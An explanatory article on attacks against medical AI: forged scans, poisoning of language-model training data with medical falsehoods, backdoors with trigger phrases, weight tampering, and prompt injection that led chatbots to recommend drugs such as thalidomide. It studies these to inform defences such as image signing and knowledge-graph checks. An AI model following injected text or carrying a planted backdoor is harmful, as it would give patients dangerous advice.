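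Five breast imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and altered mammograms. They judged only whether each image was real and gave no diagnosis, so their error rates can't be compared directly with those for the CT scans. They identified between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes. After a training session in which they saw real and altered versions side by side, two improved at spotting fakes, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced became worse. One of the two who improved went from identifying 51 percent of the fakes to 65 percent, but after the training she accepted only 49 percent of the genuine images as real.

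Even the best of the five would do poorly at screening for forgeries. Before the training, she caught 71 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 6 percent of the real images. In a set of 10,000 mammograms with one fake, she would have a 71 percent chance of catching the fake and would wrongly reject about 600 real images.

The CT study suggests that altered anatomy can defeat a hospital's software and its radiologist at once, which is a common-cause failure. The two are separate safeguards against faint noise, at least if the radiologist looks at every image.

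The attack on CT scans requires more access than billing fraud, because the attacker must intercept the scan after it leaves the scanner and before the radiologist sees it. Mirsky and colleagues showed this was possible by intercepting and altering scans in a covert security test at a working hospital that did not encrypt its internal image traffic. The possible motives they list go beyond fraud and include murder, frightening a political candidate out of an election, and extortion in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones.

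### Whether attackers would bother

Sceptics accept these experiments but doubt that anyone would carry out such attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no compelling example of a real product that an attacker could defeat only with an alteration no human could detect. People who evade spam or copyright filters make obvious changes, because nobody they need to deceive is looking closely. Cheque forgers succeed without attacking the software that reads cheques. An attacker may not need to alter anything, since every model makes mistakes and the attacker can look for inputs it already gets wrong. The skin classifier described above, for example, misjudged about one in eight unaltered photographs.

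Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from calculated alterations of this kind. They argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is usually guesswork and knowledge of the field. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place used only their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove" the claim in their title yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise reports that there is still no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients against software that detects network intrusions.

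In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris make the sceptical argument that deals most directly with medicine. They argue that an attacker who could get into a hospital's systems and alter a scan undetected could achieve the same result with less effort by changing the patient's record. They attribute the lack of observed real-world attacks to the difficulty of obtaining full access to a model. In one evaluation they report, attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time with full access, but at most 33 percent of the time with the imperfect knowledge a real attacker would have.

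None of these authors describes a real attack on a clinical imaging model, and neither do Finlayson's two papers. After years of publicity, the lack of reported attacks is some evidence that they are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for spam. People see the spam that reaches their inboxes, whereas a successfully altered scan looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. A hospital that keeps no protected record of the original scan has no simple way to tell the difference afterwards.

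Finlayson answered early critics in a *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) and conceded much of their criticism. He agreed that attacks on imaging systems were hypothetical, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use such attacks to injure patients, noting that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade but few seemed to want to. Adversarial attacks were far from his biggest worry about medical AI, and he was more concerned about models being used on populations that differ from the ones they were trained on.

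Finlayson argued that the motive for such attacks exists and that people already act on it. On the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues use, any input designed to make a model err is an adversarial example, whether or not the change is visible. Finlayson argued that billing staff who try combinations of codes until one gets through are therefore already attacking the insurers' models, though the technique is unsophisticated. He expected people to start manipulating images in the same gradual way. Doctors who would never submit another patient's photograph might feel comfortable rotating a picture or choosing the most favourable of the many they had taken. Rotation alone can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle.

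This reply is persuasive about fraud, and it shows where the objection from Raff and colleagues fails. An intruder who wants to harm a patient would find it easier to change the record than the image. But changing the record doesn't help a dishonest clinic, which writes the record itself. The insurer in Finlayson's example asks for an image because it doesn't trust that record. The reply also weakens the case for worrying about calculated noise. If clinics can get what they want by choosing among genuine photographs, the sceptics are probably right that few will bother with anything more elaborate.

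### When to intervene

Finlayson and colleagues weighed the risks of acting early against attacks on medical AI with the risks of waiting. Acting early might make systems harder to manipulate, but it might also commit hospitals to the wrong threat model and to rules that get in the way when a different attack appears. The early designers of the internet often left problems for users to solve once they arose. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the paper's co-authors, has called this approach the procrastination principle.

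Finlayson and his colleagues advised against keeping vulnerable models out of use until they are made robust, because nobody knew how to build a model that was both highly accurate and robust, and patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. They recommended smaller steps that regulators could add to the existing rules for clinical laboratories, starting with a record of each image when it is captured. In the FAQ, Finlayson suggested that anyone buying such a system also ask whether the person sending in the data wants something different from the person running the model. When the answer is no, as it will be for many uses, a hospital can spend its effort elsewhere.

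That advice has remained sound because it ties the defence to a motive, and because a record of the original image is useful against any later alteration, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

### Signed images and hashes

Finlayson and colleagues propose recording a hash of each image, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash. The scanner would store the hash as soon as it produced the image, and an investigator could later compare it with the hash of the image that reached the model.

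The scanner can also add a digital signature to each image using a secret key, and any viewing program can check the signature without knowing the key. Mirsky and colleagues consider this the best way to detect their attack. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a place for signatures, and some suppliers of hospital image systems offered the feature in 2019, but the researchers had not seen any hospital use it. They warn that a signature is useful only if the radiologist's software checks it. They also recommend encrypting the traffic between scanners and servers. The supplier of the system they tested, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that this was "not common practice", and some systems could not do it.

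Other ways of detecting a forgery looked less promising. Hidden watermarks add noise to an image that a doctor has to read, and a method for identifying a camera by its characteristic noise did not work on CT scans without adaptation.

Signing doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, since it changes neither the model nor the image, but hospitals would have to spend money on their equipment. To indicate the scale, Finlayson and colleagues cite the switch to a newer edition of the standard disease codes, which cost large US health centres up to 20 million dollars each. Signing every image would be a different project, but it would involve many of the same old and incompatible systems.

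Signatures and hashes also detect only changes made after an image is captured, such as the alterations to the CT scans or noise that a clinic added to a stored photograph. They would not reveal that a photograph was taken at a convenient angle or picked as the best of twenty unaltered ones. They would also miss a patch on the lens, a possibility that Finlayson and colleagues raise. A hospital that fears intruders can store its own hashes, but an insurer that suspects the clinic needs them stored where the clinic cannot rewrite them. For that reason, Finlayson and colleagues also suggest having a third party process the raw images.

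### Newer tests and the price of a robust model

The studies described above tested classifiers from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates should not be used as estimates for current products. More recent evidence on images is limited. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) tested defences for a skin lesion classifier. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers include altered images with the correct labels in the training data. It reduced the success of evasion attacks by 58 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 12 percent and required 1.8 times the training time. Combining adversarial training with filters that clean up each image blocked 72 percent of altered inputs and reduced accuracy by only 3 percent.

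These figures only weakly support any particular defence. The paper describes its data-poisoning experiment in detail but explains much less about how evasion was measured, and it reports no test against an adaptive attacker. However, earlier work also found that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Raff and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by using the robust model, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, that the robust model resists them, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model is then better only if z is smaller than A × p. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, A × p is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more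 than 94.05 percent accurate.

If adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, from 90 percent to 78 percent, attacks would have to make up more than 0.12 / 0.90, or about 13 percent, of all images before the robust model did less harm. No one has suggested that hospitals face anything like that. The formula assumes that errors caused by attacks and ordinary errors do equal harm. This is fair for patients, because an unnoticed tumour is equally dangerous whether or not someone hid it. It is less fair for an insurer, which may lose far more to an organised fraud than to scattered mistakes. The formula also treats the attack rate p as fixed, but a fraud that works will attract imitators. Even so, the result is a strong reason to try signatures and random audits before accepting a less accurate diagnosis for everyone. Methods with a mathematical guarantee involve the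 same trade-off.

The expertise that a calculated attack requires is becoming cheaper, which weakens part of the sceptical case. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written description of a security audit that included attacks on the model. The agents had to write the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. The models under test used tables of patient data, not images, and the agents had a copy of each model, which an outside attacker would seldom have. At that price, a hospital that has never tested its models can no longer give cost as an excuse. Attackers' lack of skill will also protect those models less than it did when Finlayson and his critics were arguing.

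## False medical knowledge put into language models

An adversary who plants false statements in a language model's training text could mislead the model about a whole subject, and so affect everyone who asks about it, whereas an altered scan misleads a model about one patient. This kind of data poisoning requires no access to a hospital's systems. Medicine is exposed to it because doctors and patients use models trained partly on the open web, where anyone can publish.

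### How a model absorbs a falsehood

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. If enough pages recommend a useless drug for a disease, the model becomes more likely to recommend it too. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that medical experts cannot realistically screen datasets of this size.

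Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the main experiment on planted medical falsehoods in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, and sorted its 22 parts by how easily an outsider could have added unchecked text. They judged seven vulnerable, including copies of web pages, forum posts and video subtitles. Most of The Pile's medical terms come from two collections of biomedical research, which they counted as stable, but web pages also contribute a significant share. They counted Wikipedia as stable too, because its editors police it, but acknowledged that a well-timed edit could end up in a dataset before anyone removed it.

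Developers discard much of the web text they collect, so text planted on a web page may not reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion pages are a feasible way to get planted text into training data. They also developed a method for estimating how much of it survives collection and filtering, which earlier studies had ignored.

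### Why poison a model instead of attacking it in use

A seller might want models to recommend a worthless supplement, and a propagandist might want them to repeat false claims about vaccines. A saboteur might want to harm patients or make a competitor's product fail. All three can poison a model's training data without access to the model itself. According to Alber's article, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, they only have to "host harmful information online".

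The same text can also reach several developers, and many hospitals can use each developer's model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one poisoned commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. Taking down the web page does not change a model that has already learned from it. Language models also make false statements without any attack, so a planted error looks like an ordinary one.

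Attackers who plant false text in training data cannot be sure that a developer will use it, and they may wait months for a model trained on it. Someone who wants to influence a particular hospital's system soon would do better to attack the system in use. Similarly, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers prompt injection often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

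### The experiment on The Pile

Alber's team chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5 percent of its documents, according to TechSpot. The team attacked ten topics in each field and kept the others for comparison. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 5,000 false articles on each attacked topic, or 150,000 in all. The articles cost less than 100 dollars per 50,000.

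They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained one on the unaltered data and two for each field, one on data in which misinformation made up 0.5 percent of the tokens and the other on data in which it made up 1 percent. Reviewers who did not know which model had written a passage judged whether the passage could harm a patient.

The poisoned models produced more harmful text about both the attacked topics and medical topics that the team had not attacked. They were trained on a large amount of misinformation, though. At the 0.5 percent level, about 157 million of a model's 31.4 billion training tokens were misinformation. The 50,000 articles for its field averaged 600 tokens each, or about 30 million in total, so the model must have been trained on each article about five times.

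To find out how little misinformation would be enough, the researchers reduced the dose in further experiments on vaccines, including some with models of 4 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001 percent, or one token in 100,000:

100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens.

One million tokens of false medical text is about 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each, which cost five dollars to generate. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Poisoning the same share of its training data, 0.001%, would take 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles, and cost less than 100 dollars.

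At the 0.001 percent level, Alber's team reported a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This presumably means percentage points, because a relative increase of 4.8 percent would be far too small to detect in the hundreds of passages the reviewers read. TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of the answers at this level contained incorrect information, which is a total rather than an increase. Most of the model's answers were still harmless, so a user who tried a few questions could easily miss the problem.

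The experiment has other limits. Carew, a physician who reviewed it for other doctors, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant one. Unlike commercial chatbots, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they only continued a piece of text. The researchers also put the false articles directly into the training data, so the experiment did not measure how many would have passed a developer's filters.

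### Why the benchmarks did not reveal it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions mostly taken from medical exams or research abstracts. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 test questions based on professional exams. Few questions in such a set are likely to concern the attacked topics, so a model can learn dozens of falsehoods without its score falling much. Models this small probably also do little better than guessing on difficult exam questions. If so, their scores had little room to fall, and the result is less informative about larger models.

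However, other studies found the same weakness in benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar medical benchmark scores after training on poisoned examples. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities and compared them with models given the same amount of training on true ones. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, one model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than its counterpart trained on true ones.

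A hospital could instead ask the model directly about the facts that matter most. Tian and Rizoiu found that such direct tests can overstate or understate how much false training affects choices based on a model's answers. In each game, a model answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule chose a city from the answers. At the highest dose of false training, the eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests, but the training increased the rule's false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. At a lower dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries when tested directly, yet those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. If medical models behave similarly, a hospital needs to test a model's recommendations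 about patients as well as its knowledge of the relevant facts.

Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving a model's answers. They instructed it to follow the best evidence and avoid harm, gave it relevant research abstracts, and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. This is weak evidence about commercial products, because models trained to follow instructions may benefit more from these methods. The test with abstracts was also small, since the search found only nine different abstracts for all the prompts.

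### Checking answers against known medical relations

Because it is hard to find the falsehoods in the training data or remove them from the model, Alber's team checked the model's answers instead. They used a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them, such as which drug may treat which disease. Their graph contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations, which other researchers had extracted automatically from the biomedical literature.

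The check works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into simple statements, each consisting of two concepts and a relation between them.
2. A smaller model matches the words to the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" also finds "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the relation in the graph and flags the statement as potentially harmful if it isn't there.

The program has to handle negative statements separately. The graph has no entry for aspirin treating a stroke caused by bleeding, so the program has to classify the statement that aspirin does not treat such a stroke as correct.

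The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages, and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.7 percent. The check missed the other 8.1 percent of harmful passages, which count as missed demands on a safety function.

False activations are a bigger problem than these figures suggest. The check's overall accuracy was 78.1 percent. Together, the four figures imply that about 71 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56 percent of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every test passage would have had an F1 score of about 83 percent.

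In practice, far fewer answers would be harmful. If 70 of a model's 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would, at the same rates, flag about 64 of them and about 520 of the 930 harmless ones. Only about one in nine flagged answers would be harmful, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Some of the check's errors come from breaking the text into statements. When people extracted the statements by hand, the reported figures imply that the check flagged about 22 percent of harmless passages, though the mix of passages was different. The check was almost perfect on artificial statements built from the graph's entries.

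Another limit is that the graph can only confirm what it contains, so it cannot distinguish a correct statement about a new treatment from an invented one. When the researchers tried a larger and better-known medical database, they found only about 11 percent of the true, harmless relations in it. It had no link between appendicitis and surgery to remove the appendix. The graph's relations also cover things such as causes, treatments and side effects, but not doses or how urgently a patient needs care, where false advice can be just as dangerous.

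NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior author works, says the method runs in near-real time on ordinary computers and works with any language model. Its main strength is its independence from the model, because poisoned training data does not alter the graph. But with this many false alarms, it is better suited to flagging answers for a person to review than to blocking them automatically.

### Share or number

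Alber estimated that poisoning Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, assuming that an attacker has to supply a fixed share of the training data. If so, poisoning becomes harder as datasets grow. If a fixed number of articles is enough, the 2,000 that affected the smaller model would also affect Llama 2, and larger datasets would offer no protection.

The strongest evidence that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, whatever the model's size, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.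 The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

The team found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The team planted the other by fine-tuning finished models (training them further on a smaller set of examples), and it made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

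| | Alber and colleagues | Souly and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | False medical statements | Gibberish |
| Trigger phrase | None | Required |
| Model size | 1.3 and 4 billion parameters | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters |
| Smallest dose that worked | About 2,000 articles, 1 million tokens | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens |
| Share of training data | 0.001% | 0.00016% to 0.0035% |

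The two results may not conflict. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model repeats statements in proportion to how often they appear in its training data. If 1,000 passages correctly say that a vaccine is safe and 10 say that it is dangerous, the model gives the false answer about 1 percent of the time. If the developer collects ten times as much text, with 10,000 correct passages and the same 10 false ones, the model gives the false answer only 0.1 percent of the time. The result then depends on the share of passages on the topic that are false. But if a trigger phrase appears only in the 250 poisoned documents, additional text doesn't contradict them. The attack then depends on the number of poisoned documents, because the model only needs enough examples to learn the connection.

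Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors with a trigger, so their result does not show that 250 false articles would change what a model tells patients about vaccines. A trigger also works only if it appears in the user's question, and a phrase that patients often use will also be common in clean text. The study did not include medical content or models above 13 billion parameters. It also did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into a commercial assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

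Tian and Rizoiu planted real misinformation without a trigger, using misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. After training on 100 such passages, a model falsely claimed in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested large numbers of people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. But the passages made up 1.76 percent of the additional training text, a far larger share than anyone could expect to supply to a developer who trains on the whole web.

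The number of poisoned examples and their share of the data may both be poor predictors of whether an attack on fine-tuning works. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it did so 72 percent of the time. The number of poisoned examples had not changed, and their share had fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent. A hospital that tests a suspicious dataset on its own could therefore conclude that it is harmless, then create the backdoor by combining it with good data.

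Abtahi and colleagues treat the dispute as settled in their framework, published in January 2026. Drawing on 41 earlier studies, they state that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, and that 100 to 500 are typically enough to compromise a health-care system at least 60 percent of the time. In their hypothetical opening example, a cancer detector begins to miss early lung tumours in certain groups of patients after an insider adds 250 images to a training set of a million. Souly's experiments used language models, so they cannot show that this attack would work with images. Abtahi and colleagues label their eight attack scenarios as projections, not documented incidents, and express medium confidence in five and low confidence in three.

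The framework is more useful on how such an attack might escape notice. It estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, partly because the errors would resemble known inequalities in care and partly because privacy rules make it harder to compare records across hospitals. It proposes running several different models on the same cases and having clinicians investigate any disagreements. This method would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned text, a common-cause failure. The framework neither validates the method nor assesses its cost.

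Developers should assume that a few hundred documents could be enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger, whatever the size of the dataset. For ordinary medical falsehoods, the better guess is that success depends on the poisoned share of the text on that topic, at least until someone repeats Alber's experiment with a fixed number of articles and datasets of different sizes.

### Tampering with a finished model

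An adversary who can alter a model's weights doesn't need to poison its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights was enough to insert false medical facts. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. Goh and colleagues warn that someone could publish such a model for others to download, and they advise hospitals to verify a model's origin and any changes made to it.

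An attacker can alter even a genuine model while it is running by corrupting the memory that holds its weights. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack that causes memory faults in an Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. A single changed bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The attacker had to be able to run a program on the same processor as the victim, which can happen when customers share a machine in a data centre. The researchers demonstrated the faults on one Nvidia processor, the A6000, with its error correction switched off.

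Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data so it can repair a single changed bit and usually detect two. On the A6000, switching it on slowed AI models by up to 10 percent and reduced the available memory by about 6 percent, which is a modest drawback for a model that advises on treatment. A classifier that suddenly gets almost everything wrong is easier to notice than a model with a few planted falsehoods, so this result is better evidence that an attacker could disable a medical model than that an attacker could subtly mislead its users.

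Research by the security company Eclypsium comes closer to the second danger. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN story from October 2026, reported that attacks on hardware could make chatbots give dangerous answers. According to a Taiwanese report on the same research, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), Eclypsium altered a model's weights remotely, and the model then advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care, a missed demand and possibly a fatal one. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would not notice it. The company used Nvidia equipment for the demonstration but said the problem was not limited to Nvidia.

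Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on access to memory block this route. Those controls matter because error correction repairs accidental or induced faults but cannot detect a change that an intruder writes to memory in the normal way. Comparing the model file on disk with the supplier's original would not reveal the change either, because that file would still be intact. A hospital would have to check the copy in memory as well, or reload the model regularly from a file it has verified.

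## Hidden instructions that change medical advice

Unlike poisoning or tampering, prompt injection changes the model's input during a conversation and not the model itself, so a hospital that compared its model with the supplier's original would find no difference.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from information

A medical chatbot receives text from several sources. The company that runs it writes standing instructions, for example to recommend emergency care for chest pain. The patient types a question, and the software may add a page from a guideline or part of the patient's record. The software then joins all this text into one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts its answer.

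Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. Models learn this priority from examples and usually follow it, but nothing in the software enforces it. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, write that language models have "no formal way to tell instructions from data". A well-written database program, by contrast, stores whatever a clerk types into the surname field as a surname and never runs it as a command. Some newer designs try to build a similar separation around a language model.

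The problem is harder in medicine because medical documents are full of legitimate instructions. A discharge letter may tell the patient to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation, and a model that ignored every instruction in the letter would be dangerous.

Planted text can also change a decision without giving an order. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) define prompt injection more broadly, to include any planted text meant to change a decision. Six of the eight attacks they tested argued for a wrong answer instead of demanding it. In one case, a false note citing expert consensus led an AI system to recommend reassurance for a newborn who had been exposed to HIV and needed preventive drugs. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from information would still have to assess whether the note was true.

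### Where the text can come from

Goh and colleagues list websites, emails, imported clinical notes and outside documents as possible sources of injected text. Patient records are vulnerable because doctors copy text into them from earlier notes and other systems, often without knowing who wrote it. Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in medical images and discharge letters. The supplier of an app or plug-in can add instructions that its users never see, and a malicious browser extension can change a patient's message after the patient types it.

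These routes give the adversary different amounts of influence. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions the most authority and to follow most of what the user asks. Models should not follow any instructions they find in a retrieved document. An attack is therefore easier in an experiment that puts the hostile text in the user's message than in one that puts it in a document.

### The experiment with simulated patients

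The best-known medical experiment put the attack in the user's message. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) used 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. In each, the attack tried to make the model recommend a particular unsuitable substance. The least dangerous was red ginseng, which might delay proper care for diabetes or high blood pressure. The most dangerous included thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea.

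The team tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each of the 12 scenarios three times on each model with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. Each dialogue had six turns. In the third, the patient asked for treatment and the researchers' software added the hidden text. The model made its main recommendation in the fourth turn, the patient asked about safety in the fifth, and the model gave follow-up advice in the sixth.

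The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 dialogues (94.4 percent), while the models made unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave the attacker's recommendation in all 36 of their dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36.

The manipulated recommendation was still present in the sixth turn of 75 of the 108 dialogues (69.4 percent). It lasted that long in 30 of 36 dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and 31 of 36 with Gemini, but in only 14 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. The attack does not account for all of this persistence. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked dialogues still contained the bad advice at the end, but 10 of 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate advice.

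The article's figures for the different levels of harm contain a mistake. Each scenario produced nine attacked dialogues, so the five scenarios listed as extremely harmful produced 45 and the four listed as highly harmful produced 36. The article's text swaps these two totals.

| Harm level | Scenarios | Attacked dialogues | Success as printed | Success matching the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
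| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The individual failed attacks confirm that the two figures are swapped in the article. The three failures at the extremely high level were Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals to recommend thalidomide. The other three failures with that model were in opioid scenarios about coughs and flu, which are rated high in the list. The correction makes little difference to the result, but the figure of 91.7 percent for the most dangerous scenarios appears in the article's summary, and Hauke and colleagues repeat it.

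In October 2025, the team also tried the thalidomide scenario on three then-flagship models. This time, code like that in a malicious browser extension added the hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five of five dialogues, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack. In the remaining Claude dialogue, the hidden text affected the model's early answers, but it then corrected itself.

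### What an attacker in the browser could already do

One objection to the browser scenario is that an adversary who can change what the patient sends can probably also change what the patient sees. They could replace the model's safe advice on the screen, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. Lee and colleagues themselves mention altered responses as one possible route.

The scenario is a weak description of what an attacker who can change what the patient's browser displays would do. Injection might save the attacker some work, because the real model would then answer the patient's follow-up questions consistently, but the attacker could use their own model for that. Injection would also leave the hostile text in the chatbot company's records, while changing the display would not.

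The experiment still shows that once the hostile text reached the models, their safety training did not reliably stop them from recommending a drug well known to be dangerous. This failure matters most where an attacker can add text but cannot touch the screen, as with a web page or a shared medical record. Lee and colleagues did not test those routes, and their success rates probably overstate the danger there.

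Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) used *MPIB*, a set of test cases for medical prompt injection, to test 13 openly available models. The hostile instructions were either in the user's message (a direct attack) or in a retrieved document (an indirect attack). With no added defence, direct attacks produced severely harmful answers in about 80 percent of cases, averaged across the models, and indirect attacks did so in about 28 percent. The difference was larger for some models, such as Qwen-2.5-72B, which gave severely harmful answers to 65.7 percent of direct attacks and 7.8 percent of indirect ones.

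That comparison is rough, because the two kinds of attack used different medical questions. A language model graded the answers, and when the team's software could not read a grade, as happened about 27 percent of the time, the team counted the answer as harmful. Hostile documents also led to at least moderately harmful answers in more than half of the cases on every model.

The test on flagship models is too small to give a precise success rate. With five successes in five attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48 to 100 percent. All 15 attacks used the same scenario, so they don't show how often the models would have given other dangerous advice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the results from October 2025 don't show whether those resist the same attack.

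### When the supplier writes the instructions

The attacker may also be the company that provides the app. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang and colleagues consider a company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model and adds malicious instructions that users can't see. A drug maker could use this to sell more of its product, or a clinic to sell more scans.

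The researchers used discharge notes from intensive care patients at a hospital in Boston, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They tried to make the models advise against a COVID-19 vaccine, recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and order unnecessary scans. They first used hidden instructions, and then separately fine-tuned models on harmful answers. The table gives the share of patients for whom GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made each recommendation.

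| Recommendation | No attack | Hidden instructions | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

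The older GPT-4 was no safer. Hidden instructions cut its vaccine recommendations from 100 percent of patients to 4 percent and raised its recommendations of the drug combination from 0.5 to 80.6 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful answers had almost the same effect. Some of the manipulated answers would have been dangerous in ways the attack had not specified, such as one recommending an MRI scan for an unconscious patient with a pacemaker.

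These results provide little evidence about whether models can separate instructions from information, because the hidden text was in the position reserved for the operator, where developers want a model to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues recommend making all such instructions visible to users, which would help against this adversary even if better training did not.

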